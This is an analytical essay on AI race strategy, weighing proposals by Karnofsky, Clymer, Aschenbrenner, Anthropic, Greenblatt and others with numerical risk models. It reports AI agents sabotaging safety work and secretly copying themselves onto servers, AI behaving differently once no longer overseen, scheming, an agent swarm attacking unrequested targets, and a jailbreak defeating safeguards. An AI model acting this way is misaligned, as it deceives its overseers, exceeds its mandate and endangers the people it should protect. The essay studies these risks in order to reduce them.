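Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, builds a larger strategy on similar mechanisms. He starts from what he calls the deployment problem. A company close to building extremely powerful AI could cause a catastrophe by moving too fast, but if it moves too slowly, someone less careful may cause one. If it builds a system that is both powerful and safe, it still has to decide what to do about everyone else. He compares the situation to a race through a minefield in which a single mine can kill all the racers.

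He hopes that at any given time the cautious actors together can contain the incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. Cautious developers would share safety techniques widely but guard their models' parameters, and they might merge or buy stakes in one another so that they have less reason to race. Once they had safe and powerful systems, they would use them to find security holes, do alignment research, watch for dangerous projects and build the next generation of safe systems.

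In Karnofsky's main scenario, the careful company has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy comparable AI. He thinks a small lead could grow because governments and customers would prefer systems they know to be safe, and the resulting income and computing power would help the cautious side build better ones.

The lead could also shrink. Suppose cautious developers control 55 percent of the world's AI resources. If their resources grow by 10 percent a month and everyone else's by 5 percent, they have 79 percent after two years. If careful work is slow and expensive enough to reverse the two growth rates, they end up with 29 percent. So the strategy depends heavily on the alignment tax, the extra cost or delay of building a system safely. Karnofsky finds the situation nerve-wracking even if safety takes only about 10 percent more effort, because there could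 be many developers and some of them won't make that effort.

He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, who owns a large stake in the company. This matters because one of his recommendations is a successful and careful AI company. He calls it the trickiest of them, since a company can always find reasons to move fast and worry about safety later. But his argument doesn't depend on trusting any one company. He also recommends common standards, better alignment research and stronger security against theft, and he thinks even modest progress on any of them would help.

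Whether Karnofsky's plan is peaceful depends on how forcefully the cautious actors have to impose its standards. The standards are voluntary at first but become harder to ignore as more companies adopt them. In his most ambitious version, the United States enforces them on other countries, without a treaty if necessary.

| Step in Karnofsky's strategy | Effect on a careless developer | Is it coercive? |
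|---|---|---|
| Safe AI repairs software and competes for work | Its own systems can do less harm and earn less | No |
| Leading companies agree to test their models for dangerous abilities | It can ignore the agreement | No |
| Employees and customers avoid companies that won't take part | It struggles to recruit and sell | No |
| Governments turn the tests into law | It has to comply or shut down at home | Yes at home, though lawful; no abroad |
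| States that refuse inspections lose access to the safest AI | Its government comes under pressure | Disputed |
| Governments threaten or attack foreign projects | It has to stop | Yes |

Withholding AI products from states that refuse inspections is the hardest step between countries to classify as peaceful or coercive. As with export controls, the answer depends on the baseline. If a country can't protect its computers from hostile AI without these products, the demand for inspections is close to a threat, even though the supplier uses no force. The better the leader is at building defences that everyone needs, the more power it has to coerce others by withholding them.

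Karnofsky gives three ways the gentler measures could fail. Alignment methods that worked on early systems might stop working on stronger ones. Attack might be so much easier than defence that a few dangerous systems could do catastrophic damage even when safe ones have several times their resources. Or careless developers might invest more and pull ahead. If the gentler measures do fail, he would have governments suppress dangerous projects by whatever means necessary, including cyberattacks and military threats. His dispute with Yudkowsky is therefore partly about timing. Karnofsky thinks the world may never need force, and he would rather governments used it than a company.

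### What one company could do

A company can't pass laws or inspect foreign data centres, so it needs a narrower plan. Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* provides one for Magma, an imaginary developer whose name also appears in Karnofsky's scenario. Clymer assumes that Magma was within a few months of the frontier in early 2025, though not necessarily in first place, that AI will be able to automate AI research by early 2028 at the latest, and that vastly superhuman systems might follow within another year.

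Magma can reduce the danger from other developers' AI in four ways. It can slow the spread of dangerous systems, mostly by protecting its own from theft, but also by sharing the benefits of AI with those who agree to hold back. It can make safety cheaper by giving away its research. It can give other developers more reason to be careful, for instance by publishing clear examples of misalignment or campaigning for regulation. And it can help defend the world against unsafe systems, for example by searching the internet for rogue AI agents or strengthening the armed forces of democracies.

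Clymer thinks early preparation helps defence less than it helps the other three. Defending against broadly superhuman AI will probably require AI of similar strength, which may be able to work out for itself how to defend people. One useful preparation would be to win customers in government and the armed forces beforehand, so that there are buyers ready to use the defensive systems.

The plan covers the period until one of three outcomes. Magma might automate its research so completely that it no longer needs human researchers. It might join a coordinated pause of more than about four months. Or it might slow down alone and let others overtake it, which Clymer calls self-destruction.

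Magma wouldn't have to build a safe superintelligence itself. It could automate its research by building AI researchers at least as capable and trustworthy as its human ones and handing the remaining work to them. Clymer expects a recovery phase after this handoff, in which people still have some chance of noticing and correcting a mistake, though that chance may be small. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes how AI agents could sabotage safety work or secretly run copies of themselves on the developer's own servers. It also points out that more automation could make human oversight less effective, which would make mistakes harder to notice.

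This is why Clymer ranks the pause first and advises Magma to choose it whenever it has a plausible chance of succeeding. Clymer thinks it is crazy to build superhuman minds, and to leave the job to AI agents that have only just come into existence. During a pause, society could benefit from roughly human-level AI without going straight on to something much more dangerous. Magma would also not have to choose between trusting its AI researchers and leaving the frontier to less careful companies.

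Clymer also tells Magma to develop more capable AI as fast as it can until AI agents make AI software research roughly three times faster than it was in 2024. During this period, Clymer would let safety work slow progress by no more than about 5 percent. Clymer thinks that AI systems probably can't cause an extreme catastrophe before that point, and that there is too little political will to slow down for a pause by Magma to lead others to pause. By moving quickly, Magma gains money, influence, better demonstrations of the danger and AI systems that can help with safety research.

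Most of the expected benefit comes from those AI research assistants. If they made safety research ten times faster for eight months, researchers would finish work that would otherwise take more than six years. Clymer therefore wants Magma to spend the early period learning how to get reliable work out of AI agents and how to check it. As the systems become more capable, the risks rise, competition becomes more dangerous, and the lack of reliable safety methods limits how much useful work the agents can do. Clymer thinks Magma should probably slow down considerably at some point after the threefold speedup, but can't say exactly when.

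The advice makes sense for one company that can't influence the others. If several companies follow it, each one's progress gives the rest a reason to hurry, and they all reach the dangerous stage sooner. Clymer lists increased competitive pressure as a drawback of moving fast but judges it to be low early on. The advice depends heavily on that judgement, because if it is wrong, Magma will have helped use up the time it wanted for a pause.

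If there is no prospect of a pause and Magma is among the leaders, Clymer would have it carry on towards automated research, since it can keep doing safety work and could still drop out later. If it is about to fall decisively behind, it should stop competing and use its remaining money, staff and chips for safety work and for persuading governments to step in. Dropping out would show that Magma meant its warnings, whereas a company that asks for a slowdown while still competing might only be trying to catch up.

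One reader of Clymer's plan thought there was perhaps a 15 percent chance that the major actors would listen if OpenAI, which the reader considered the leader at the time, shut down and said it couldn't contain its own AI. The reader expected them to ignore a company further behind. If the reader is right, the plan reserves this step for a company that has little left to give up, even though it would have the most influence if the leader took it.

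### What the peaceful routes depend on

All four writers' arguments depend on a period in which AI is powerful enough to help greatly but not yet able to take over. Christiano expects such a period because he thinks AI will improve at research gradually. He expects it to make small contributions, by suggesting ideas and spotting flaws, long before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can do that, he expects it to greatly speed up alignment research too. Critch's argument likewise relies on AI capabilities that shock people before anyone has AGI.

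A gradual transition could still be fast. Christiano thinks the world could become unrecognisable within years, or possibly months, of AI first having a large impact. Clymer's scenario is about as fast. If the helpful period lasts only a few months, a lead of similar length could determine whether a careful developer can use it at all.

One reader of Christiano's essay doubted that there would be much of a helpful period. This reader expected the dangerous systems to come from a different line of research than today's language models, one that produces AI that learns by acting and plans with its own model of the world. The reader thought this approach might produce an AI capable of destroying the world a couple of years after becoming dominant, or immediately. If it happened immediately, there would be no frightening demonstrations to show to governments, and no aligned systems of the same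 kind to compete with the first unaligned one.

The peaceful routes also work best when several actors have AI of similar strength. Christiano's aligned systems have to be about as capable as the unaligned one they are crowding out, and Karnofsky's cautious actors have to be strong enough together to contain the rest. This is hard to reconcile with relying on one actor's lead for protection. If a company is only a few months ahead, others can still check its work, compete with it and object. A lead of many years gives the company more time, but nobody can then stop it from using its power however it likes. That makes its promise not to use force harder to believe, and gives other states the reason to fear it that Christiano describes.

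Finally, the early systems have to be safe enough to use. Critch depends on this least, since governments can regulate AI and build emergency shutdown devices without trusting a powerful AI, but it is essential for the others. Karnofsky thinks that aligning AI of roughly human ability could be anything from trivial to extremely hard, and that testing may not reveal which, because people can only observe how an AI behaves while they have power over it, and it may behave differently once it has power over them. He calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who gave his kingdom to the daughters who flattered him.

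Christiano is more optimistic about checking the work of AI systems, because in nearly every field of research it is much easier to verify a good idea than to come up with one. That helps more in judging whether a proposed safety method works than in judging whether the system that proposed it is waiting for a better opportunity. If the leader gets this wrong, its AI will already be doing the jobs, guarding the computers and equipping the armies that were supposed to hold a misaligned system back.

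## The view that a democratic lead gives time and bargaining power

Karnofsky and Clymer mainly discuss what a careful company should do. Some AI developers and strategists make a similar argument about countries. They want the United States and its democratic allies to stay well ahead of China, because a comfortable lead would give them time to make AI safe and a strong negotiating position. Fear of China taking the lead is part of the argument's appeal. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, considers this the country's biggest AI risk, according to Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

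### A deal offered by the winner

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early version of this view in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and may go from roughly human ability to well beyond it within months. He thinks that the United States would not slow down during this period if it entered it only two months ahead of China, but that a two-year lead would let it use some of that time to stop for six months and check its systems, for instance, or to move much of its computing power to alignment research.

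Aschenbrenner doesn't expect a treaty to work while the race is close. The United States and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of weapons and would have gained little by cheating. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could gain that lead by secretly breaking a treaty. He would therefore have the United States wait until it is clearly going to win, then offer China a deal. China would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. In return, the United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

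His model is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, but the comparison is awkward. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered peaceful nuclear technology to countries that mostly had no bomb. It didn't disarm America's main rival, the Soviet Union, which already had thousands of warheads. In 1946, when the United States alone had the bomb, it had offered the Soviet Union a plan to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb.

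Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence gives a much bigger advantage than the early atomic bomb did. He likens a lead of one to three years to the technological gap in the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, compared with between 20,000 and 50,000 on the Iraqi side. Yet that victory didn't produce a settlement that held without force. The United States and its allies spent the next twelve years enforcing the terms with sanctions, air patrols and occasional bombing, and then invaded Iraq.

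Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a broader strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would use AI to gain "robust military superiority", keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries, and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* points out that the coalition would also use AI to defeat censorship and help autocracies become democracies. That makes the plan less attractive to Beijing than Aschenbrenner's, because the Communist Party has little reason to accept a junior position in AI if it expects the coalition to use AI to end its rule.

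### Anthropic's two scenarios

The fullest current version of this view is Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026), which describes two possible worlds in 2028. Anthropic expects AI by then to amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center", Amodei's phrase for something like ten million people who each have the ability of a Nobel Prize winner in every field.

In the first scenario, the United States has tightened its controls on chips and made it much harder for Chinese companies to distil American models. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't match an American model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use this "breathing room" to set rules and norms for advanced AI and to secure their own computers with AI. Anthropic points to its Claude Mythos Preview model, which helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of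 2025. The American advantage also deters aggression and gives Washington leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance, trade and other disputes.

In the second scenario, China is only a few months behind. It puts its slightly weaker models to use faster than the United States does and sells cheap AI to much of the world. Companies on both sides feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, while governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

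Anthropic thinks the first scenario is achievable because China is short of computing power. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Another estimate is that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Chinese developers have stayed close partly by smuggling chips, renting American chips in other countries and distilling American models. Anthropic's main recommendations are to close the gaps in the controls, punish distillation and promote exports of American AI, all of which would also help its own business.

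The paper's evidence that Chinese developers are less careful is stronger than its evidence that a bigger American lead would make anyone more careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. But a lead over China doesn't stop American companies from racing one another.

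In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, isn't convinced that a large American lead would produce safer outcomes. He cites a theoretical study of AI races in which extra competitors increase the danger at low levels of capability but reduce it at higher ones.

### How much time a lead can buy

In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its systems safe. He liked export controls because they ease the trade-off between staying ahead and taking time to be careful. They hold the adversary back, so a country has less need to speed up to keep its lead.

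Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA* that a year later Amodei still thought it impossible to slow down, because autocracies would carry on regardless. He changed his mind in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. He had seen AI progress speed up sharply over the summer as AI systems helped to build their successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

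Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. Researchers can learn how things go wrong from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. He argues that companies can gain this time without giving up the American lead if they coordinate.

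That depends on what China does. Suppose two countries would normally progress at the same speed, and the leader is L months ahead. The leader slows to a fraction p of full speed, while the rival moves at a fraction r, which is higher than p. By the time the rival catches up, the leader has delayed its own progress by

**L(1 − p)/(r − p)**

months. If the rival doesn't slow at all, r is 1 and the delay is simply L. Slowing more gently makes the lead last longer but doesn't increase the total delay. The table assumes that the leader goes at half speed. It starts with nine months, the largest gap that Ahmed reported this autumn, and then uses the middle of Anthropic's range.

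| Lead at the start | Rival's speed | When the rival catches up | Total delay by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | Full | After 18 months | 9 months |
| 9 months | Three-quarters | After 36 months | 18 months |
| 18 months | Full | After 36 months | 18 months |
| 18 months | Three-quarters | After 72 months | 36 months |
| Any length | Half | Never | Keeps growing |

So a nine-month lead is too short to cover Amodei's extra year or two unless China also slows down. An 18-month lead could be long enough, but the United States would have none of it left by the end. Despite its optimistic title, AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) likewise warns that Washington must make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint.

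China might slow down somewhat without an agreement. The essay *America First* suggests that if developers elsewhere depend heavily on American advances, coordination among American companies would slow them too, though it calls this speculation. Ordinary safety rules would also reduce the American lead much less than a long slowdown would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power.

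A lead is enough only if alignment can be solved in the time it gives. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks a year or two is probably not nearly enough to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI speeding up the research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Nobody has good evidence on how long the research will take, but the plan works only if the time needed falls within a fairly narrow range, since no lead now under discussion would last ten years.

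### What the lead consists of

Amodei argues in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. If Chinese projects took the lead, he says, they would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid. Even if those projects avoided a disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-controlled drones.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks this argument has been asserted more than demonstrated. A country with a better model still needs minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers to field a fleet of drones. One country might have the best model while another has better robots or uses AI in more of its factories. Bauschard wants to know which capability the leader has, whether it works outside a benchmark, whether the other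 side can counter it, and whether it will outlast the next model release.

The history of electricity gives this objection some support. Ding found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly by changing communication, transport and logistics. Anthropic, by contrast, expects armies to field new AI capabilities within weeks. If armies adopt AI as slowly as they did electricity, a lead of 12 to 24 months could end before the leader's forces learn to use it. One reader criticised Ding for not taking seriously the possibility of very fast AI progress. The acceleration Amodei describes strengthens that criticism, but it doesn't show that armies can reorganise any faster.

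Cyberattacks are the strongest example for Anthropic's argument, since they don't require new factories. A model that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack is the kind of specific advantage that Bauschard asks for. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built Mythos Preview first, China's government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. Ding finds this partly plausible but doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

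Parrack (2026) gives a stronger account of the lead in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that America's real advantage is having about nine times China's computing power, rather than being a few months ahead in research. AI systems increasingly do research, so more computing power means more AI researchers and more experiments. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally capable. It could therefore match the Chinese company's pace with part of its computing power and use the rest for safety and security.

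The same chips can also run AI workers for the economy and the armed forces. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left over as China. It could then run several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker.

Parrack describes a lead in computing power, which can be measured and could be useful for many purposes. Such a lead is also harder to steal than a lead in models, since a spy can't copy a data centre. The lead could still shrink if export controls fail, or matter less if China pools its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate.

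Parrack's answer also undercuts Amodei's limit. If the United States would still have nine times the computing power after a rival caught up in research, it could slow down by more than its present lead. That is reassuring if both governments control their AI, but much less so if one unaligned system can do irreversible harm before the defenders respond, because a rival that catches up can build such a system too. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control its own AI if AI becomes powerful enough to matter more than factories and armies.

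### Export controls, deterrence and leverage

The controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment date from October 2022, and the Biden administration tightened them in 2023 and 2024, according to an issue brief from ICLE, a law and economics research centre. They come with no demand that China stop building AI, so they look more like a refusal to trade than a threat.

Enforcement can be coercive, though mainly towards countries other than China. Anthropic wants to restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, and to restrict sales and repairs of chipmaking equipment, some of which comes from allied countries. The restrictions are a joint refusal to trade if those countries agree, but coercive if Washington threatens to punish them for selling to China.

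That pressure may grow with time. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *The New Normal of US-China Economic Warfare*, compare today's controls with CoCom, the system Western countries used to restrict technology exports to the Soviet bloc. They expect a long, grinding campaign in which allies may become less willing to take part.

Deterrence is easier to classify because it rests on a threat. A government holds back from attacking because it fears the response. Few people would object to threatening an aggressor, but that threat leaves China free to train any AI it likes at home. To prevent dangerous training, the United States would have to threaten China over the training itself, which is a coercive use of its lead. Even that threat wouldn't deter an accident, since a developer that loses control of its system hasn't chosen to attack anyone.

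Barnett and Scher warn that a nuclear-armed rival might also refuse to give in. Aschenbrenner is more confident because he thinks superintelligence could remove a rival's ability to retaliate by finding hidden submarines and sabotaging missiles with tiny drones.

Anthropic expects the United States to have leverage but doesn't say what it would offer or threaten. One obvious offer would be to sell China more chips, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Ding adds that tighter controls make cooperation harder, especially if an agreement would rely on the chips themselves to verify compliance.

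In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to use what they call the threat of throttling to encourage a mutual deal. By Nozick's test, such a threat is coercive if carrying it out would leave China worse off than it would normally be. If Goldstein and Salib are right about China, the United States can't expect to keep a large lead permanently and also get a voluntary agreement. It would have to offer something closer to parity or pressure China.

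### A contest with no finish line

Anthropic expects a continuing contest for advantage, and warns that calling it a race can wrongly suggest that one side will eventually win for good. In such a contest, a lead means that each new American capability reaches China 12 to 24 months later. This delay helps with dangers that defenders can fix in that time, such as software flaws. But defenders have to repeat the work for every new generation of models, so the lead has to last until something else makes further generations safe.

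Amodei doesn't expect democracies to hold their lead forever. He told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, which he considered almost irrelevant because the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. His reasoning makes sense only if people use the critical period to achieve something that outlasts the lead.

Anthropic hopes the lead will attract allies, customers and talented researchers to a coalition that sets global norms. The coalition could bind its own companies to those norms, but it would have little commercial leverage over Chinese companies, which in Anthropic's favourable scenario have few customers outside a small group of autocracies. By 2030 the Chinese companies would have capabilities that Anthropic expects to be transformative in 2028.

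Aschenbrenner's plan has an end point, but American military power ultimately guarantees it. Without that guarantee, China's developers would have to become careful themselves, or the rest of the world would need defences against their mistakes. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. If the extra year or two produced cheap, reliable methods, and Chinese developers chose to use them, the American lead could end without the danger returning.

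## The view that a protective lead creates pressure to deploy unverified systems

A lead might give a careful developer an extra year for safety work, but that year ends when rivals catch up, whether or not the work is finished. Critics of protective leads think this deadline is itself a danger. A developer that plans to protect the world with its AI has to use it while still ahead, and the only system it has at that point may be unverified, meaning that nobody has established its alignment well enough to justify the power it would get.

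### How the pressure arises

The argument builds on Critch's warning, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, about what happens inside a team that plans to shut down its rivals by force. Such a team has to recruit people who can tolerate an adversarial stance towards the rest of the world, so it will struggle to work with outsiders. As it grows, its members may start to distrust one another too, because a new colleague who questions the plan can sound like an outsider. If the team builds something powerful, its members will feel they have to use it before competitors can shut them down or prepare a defence. Critch expects this to make them act rashly and increase the danger.

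A company that never intends to use force can come under the same time pressure. Its lead is temporary because its rivals keep working. The lead protects people only through what the company's strongest systems can do, and on Christiano's account those systems must be widely used to provide that protection. They stop giving the company an advantage once a rival catches up, so it has to deploy them before then. As a rival gets closer, another month of testing becomes harder to justify.

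Fear of a rival's AI adds to the pressure to deploy unverified systems. A company that expects a rival to cause a catastrophe will see every month of testing as a month in which the rival might deploy first, whereas a company without that fear could test its own AI for as long as its investors allowed. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace describes the resulting strategy as building a machine that takes control of the world to stop somebody else's machine from doing so destructively.

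One commenter on Critch's essay agreed that rushing would be very dangerous but thought ordinary cost-benefit analysis could deal with the danger. On this view, a team should compare the risk that its own AI is misaligned if it acts now with the risk that someone else builds a misaligned one while the team waits. The commenter asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to get this comparison systematically wrong.

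### Comparing the risks

Suppose a leader can deploy its system now, in six months or in a year. The system has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if deployed now, 20 percent after six months of safety work and 15 percent after a year. The chance that a rival deploys first is zero if the leader deploys now, 30 percent if it waits six months and 70 percent if it waits a year. The rival's system has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the first system deployed works safely, it protects everyone from later ones. These numbers are invented for illustration.

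If p is the risk from the leader's system, q the chance that the rival deploys first and r the risk from the rival's system, the total risk is

**(1 − q)p + qr**

The table also shows what happens if the rival's system is only half as dangerous, and if the rival waits as well, so that it never deploys first.

| Leader waits | Risk from its own system | Chance the rival deploys first | Total if the rival's risk is 50% | Total if the rival's risk is 25% | Total if the rival also waits |
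|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 30% | 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 6 months | 20% | 30% | 29% | 21.5% | 20% |
| 12 months | 15% | 70% | 39.5% | 22% | 15% |

With the original numbers, even a leader that wanted only to minimise the danger should deploy after six months, with a one in five chance that its system causes a catastrophe. Waiting six months is only one percentage point better than deploying at once, so a leader with a slightly more pessimistic view of the rival should deploy immediately.

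If the rival's risk is 25 percent, waiting a year is almost as good as waiting six months. The leader should wait the full year if that risk is below about 24 percent, and deploy immediately if it is above about 53 percent. If the rival also waits, the leader has no reason to hurry.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the common claim that each side in an AI race would rather build the technology whatever the other does. In the last case, a leader that cares only about avoiding catastrophe does best by waiting if its rival waits, and hurries only because it expects the rival to hurry. A leader that also wants the profits of being first might hurry even if its rival waits, though Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast isn't clearly a good idea even for someone selfish.

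The pressure also depends on the leader's belief that a working system would protect everyone. If the system gave no protection, deploying it would only add a new risk to the rival's 50 percent. If the rival is certain to deploy eventually, a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe is worth deploying only if it would prevent more than a quarter of the catastrophes the rival might cause. Someone who thinks, as Yudkowsky does, that nothing short of stopping rivals will work has no reason to rush out a system for peaceful defence.

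Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, studied a more general form of the trade-off. In Binder's model, waiting exposes the world to a background hazard of h per year, while safety research reduces the risk of deployment at a rate of s per year. The best time to deploy is when the remaining risk has fallen to

**h/(h + s)**

With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year and safety improving by 10 percent a year, the developer should accept a risk of about 1 percent. If a dangerous rival raised the background hazard to 20 percent a year, the developer should accept a risk of about 67 percent. Binder also points out that a government worried mainly about its own survival will use a higher hazard than humanity as a whole should, and so will accept more risk. A new safety technique could then backfire if it made a system safe enough for that government to deploy but still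 too dangerous for everyone else.

### What a short wait can achieve

The months just before deployment may be unusually valuable for safety. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest in the first weeks and months after a developer has the finished system, because researchers can study the system itself rather than its predecessors. He also assumes that progress slows once the easy improvements run out. In many of his calculations, the best policy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that stage quickly and then pausing for a few months or a few years before deployment.

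His calculations concern the interests of people alive today, so they count deaths from ageing and disease during a delay as a harm. They don't include a rival. But if he is right about the early gains, even a lead of a few months could greatly reduce the risk, provided the leader still has those months when its system is ready.

A pause also gives developers time to run tests. In one version of Bostrom's model, they launch the system early if it keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing. A system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20 percent of the time. Such tests expose terrible systems, but they can't reliably distinguish a 20 percent risk from a 10 percent one. If the risk didn't change between tests, a system with a 20 percent risk would pass five in a row about 33 percent of the time, and one with a 10 percent risk would do so about 59 percent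 of the time.

Bostrom stresses that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. A close rival makes that harder. After a failed test, a developer with nobody close behind can spend another year working on the system, but one with a rival two months behind may have to choose between launching anyway and giving up its lead.

### Judging a rival from a distance

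The rival's risk is the hardest number for a leader to estimate, since it can't inspect the rival's system. Suppose the leader in the earlier example thinks the rival's risk is 60 percent. It will deploy at once and accept a 30 percent risk. If the rival's risk is actually 20 percent, waiting a year would have reduced the total risk to 18.5 percent. The opposite mistake adds more risk. A leader that thinks the rival's risk is 20 percent when it is actually 60 percent will wait a year and face a total risk of 46.5 percent, instead of the 30 percent it would have faced by deploying at once.

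Leaders are more likely to overestimate the danger from a rival than to underestimate it, though, because a higher estimate justifies deploying, which they already want to do for money and prestige. Nobody from the rival is present to object. Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, expects developers to conclude easily that their own systems are safer than other people's and that they should go ahead. Two companies can each believe the other's system is more dangerous, and at least one must be wrong.

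The argument is also easy to adapt, because anyone who thinks they are the safer party can use it. In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace summarised the worry that if a safer laboratory pauses, a more reckless one will shape the future. Those who supposedly have to keep racing can be researchers in the West, or just those at one company.

William Saunders heard a version of this argument at OpenAI, where he spent three years on the alignment teams. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders (2024) recalls a discussion of OpenAI's framework for grading the risks of its models. The highest grade, "Critical", covered systems that could pose a significant danger to humanity as a whole, and the first draft didn't say whether OpenAI would release one. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether Saunders couldn't imagine wanting to release such a system. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI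 should commit not to do so unless it could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI made that commitment.

Saunders later proposed that people in such a race should keep accurate information about their rivals, weigh how bad it would be for a rival to win against the dangers of racing, and impose serious risks on others only with overwhelming evidence that doing so is better overall. The Manhattan Project shows why good information matters. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned from it once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb, because the reason for the race was gone.

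Saunders first suggested that the benefits should be perhaps ten times the harms. Some readers objected that this would cripple responsible developers, and Saunders came to prefer something like 95 percent confidence that an action does more good than harm, after allowing for bias. Deploying after six months in the example would probably fail both tests. The 20 percent risk is lower than the rival's 50 percent but much more than a tenth of it, and nobody could be 95 percent sure of such guesses about a rival.

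So there is reason to think that teams would get the commenter's comparison wrong. That doesn't mean they should never make it, since a leader that refuses to compare the risks still accepts one of them. But the people who build and profit from a system are badly placed to decide alone that a rival has forced them to deploy it.

### A plan for a leader with little time

Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2040*, published a rough draft of a detailed roadmap in 2026 for what they call Plan C, in which a responsible company is ahead but competitors will overtake it within 1 to 12 months. The name comes from *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), which orders the plans by how much political will each one needs. AI Futures Project prefers Plan A, which involves an international deal.

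Greenblatt and Larsen assume that the company's leaders will make large sacrifices to reduce the danger, such as slowing down for several months, but still lean towards going ahead. By default, the company should keep improving its AI until the AI is just capable enough to take over both AI research and the continuing work of making AI safe. It should then pause and use most of its remaining lead to make the AI trustworthy and check that it isn't scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Finally, it should hand this work over to the AI, which from then on also has to deal with threats from outside the company.

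Greenblatt and Larsen prefer to pause at that threshold because more capable AI can do more safety research in each month of the pause. A company with a longer lead could pause earlier as well, but one with only a few months has to choose when to pause. The company also has to save part of its lead for the AI systems to work after the handoff. With a six-month lead, for example, it might pause for five months and leave them one.

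Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, tentatively estimates that AI systems would have a more than 90 percent chance of managing the remaining risks with about a month's lead, assuming they are trustworthy and competent when they take over. Most of the danger therefore comes from handing off to systems that lack these qualities, and a company in a hurry may be unable to check for them.

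The main reason to hand control to AI systems instead of supervising them is speed. Suppose a rival is three months from building AI that can rapidly improve itself, and preparing for this safely would take people between 25 and 125 years of intellectual work. The leader's AI systems would have to do that work 100 to 500 times faster than people could. Requiring people to understand and approve each step would slow it down. The writer who proposed this scenario guessed that close supervision might allow a tenfold speedup but not a hundredfold one, and admitted that the size of the workload was also a guess. If a tenfold speedup is enough, the leader may not have to give up control.

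Greenblatt and Larsen say that a misaligned AI takeover is arguably the plan's most likely outcome, and that a company following it will sometimes go ahead despite substantial risk because the risk from others is higher. Redwood Research prefers buying more time to rushing a handoff, but warns that the point at which a handoff looks no worse than the alternatives "might eventually be extremely risky as we run out of time".

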